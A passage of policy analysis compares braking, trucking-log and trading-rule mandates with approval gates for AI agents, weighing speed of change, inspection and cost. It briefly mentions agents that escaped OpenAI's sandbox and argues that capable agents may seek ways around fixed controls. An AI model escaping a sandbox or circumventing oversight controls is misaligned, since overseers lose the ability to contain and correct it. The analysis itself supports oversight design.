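A car's brakes do one thing, and software can check a stock order's price and quantity against a limit. An AI agent may write to a customer, edit a database and run a program within a minute. Payments are closely comparable to stock orders, because a payment also has an amount and a recipient. Running code is much less comparable, because a single command can do thousands of different things and no obvious number distinguishes the dangerous ones. The record from trading therefore supports a mandate for a short list of well-defined actions better than it supports a general duty to gate everything an agent does.

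Agents also change faster than any of these technologies. The deadline for the stricter braking rule is thirteen years after the carmakers' pledge, and the truck mandate took seven years from the act of Congress to full effect. OpenAI replaced a shelved model in about two months. A detailed device mandate for agents could be out of date before it took effect. But the market access rule took only 22 months from proposal to full effect, and regulators still apply it because it doesn't specify any particular trading technology. The pace of change in agents is therefore a stronger argument against prescribing a device than against mandates in general.

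Inspection is the hardest problem to solve. Every useful study here relied on records that companies did not control, such as police reports, roadside inspections, exchange data and compulsory reports of toxic releases. King and Lenox observe that their study would be almost impossible in many industries, because few are measured so closely. Nobody collects comparable records of what AI agents do. A researcher can buy a car and crash-test it, but can't buy the insurer's claims agent with its particular permissions and limits. Independent checking probably did most to make the braking pledge work. A voluntary pledge on approval gates would lack it unless companies agreed to outside tests or a law required them to report failures.

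Another difference is that most of these machines, such as cars, do not look for a way around the control. Truck drivers did adapt to the logs, and are probably the closest parallel to the agents that escaped OpenAI's sandbox. But an agent can try many more ways around a control than a driver can, and thousands of copies may share the same flaw. Studies of brakes are therefore likely to overstate how well a fixed control would hold up against a capable agent.

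Mandates are more practical for AI agents in one respect, because installation cost is a weaker objection than it was in trucking. Trucking companies had to buy and fit a device in every cab, whereas an agent's actions already pass through software, where a company can add a check without new hardware. Staffing costs may be much higher than in trucking, because people have to review the actions the check stops, while a braking system works without human approval.
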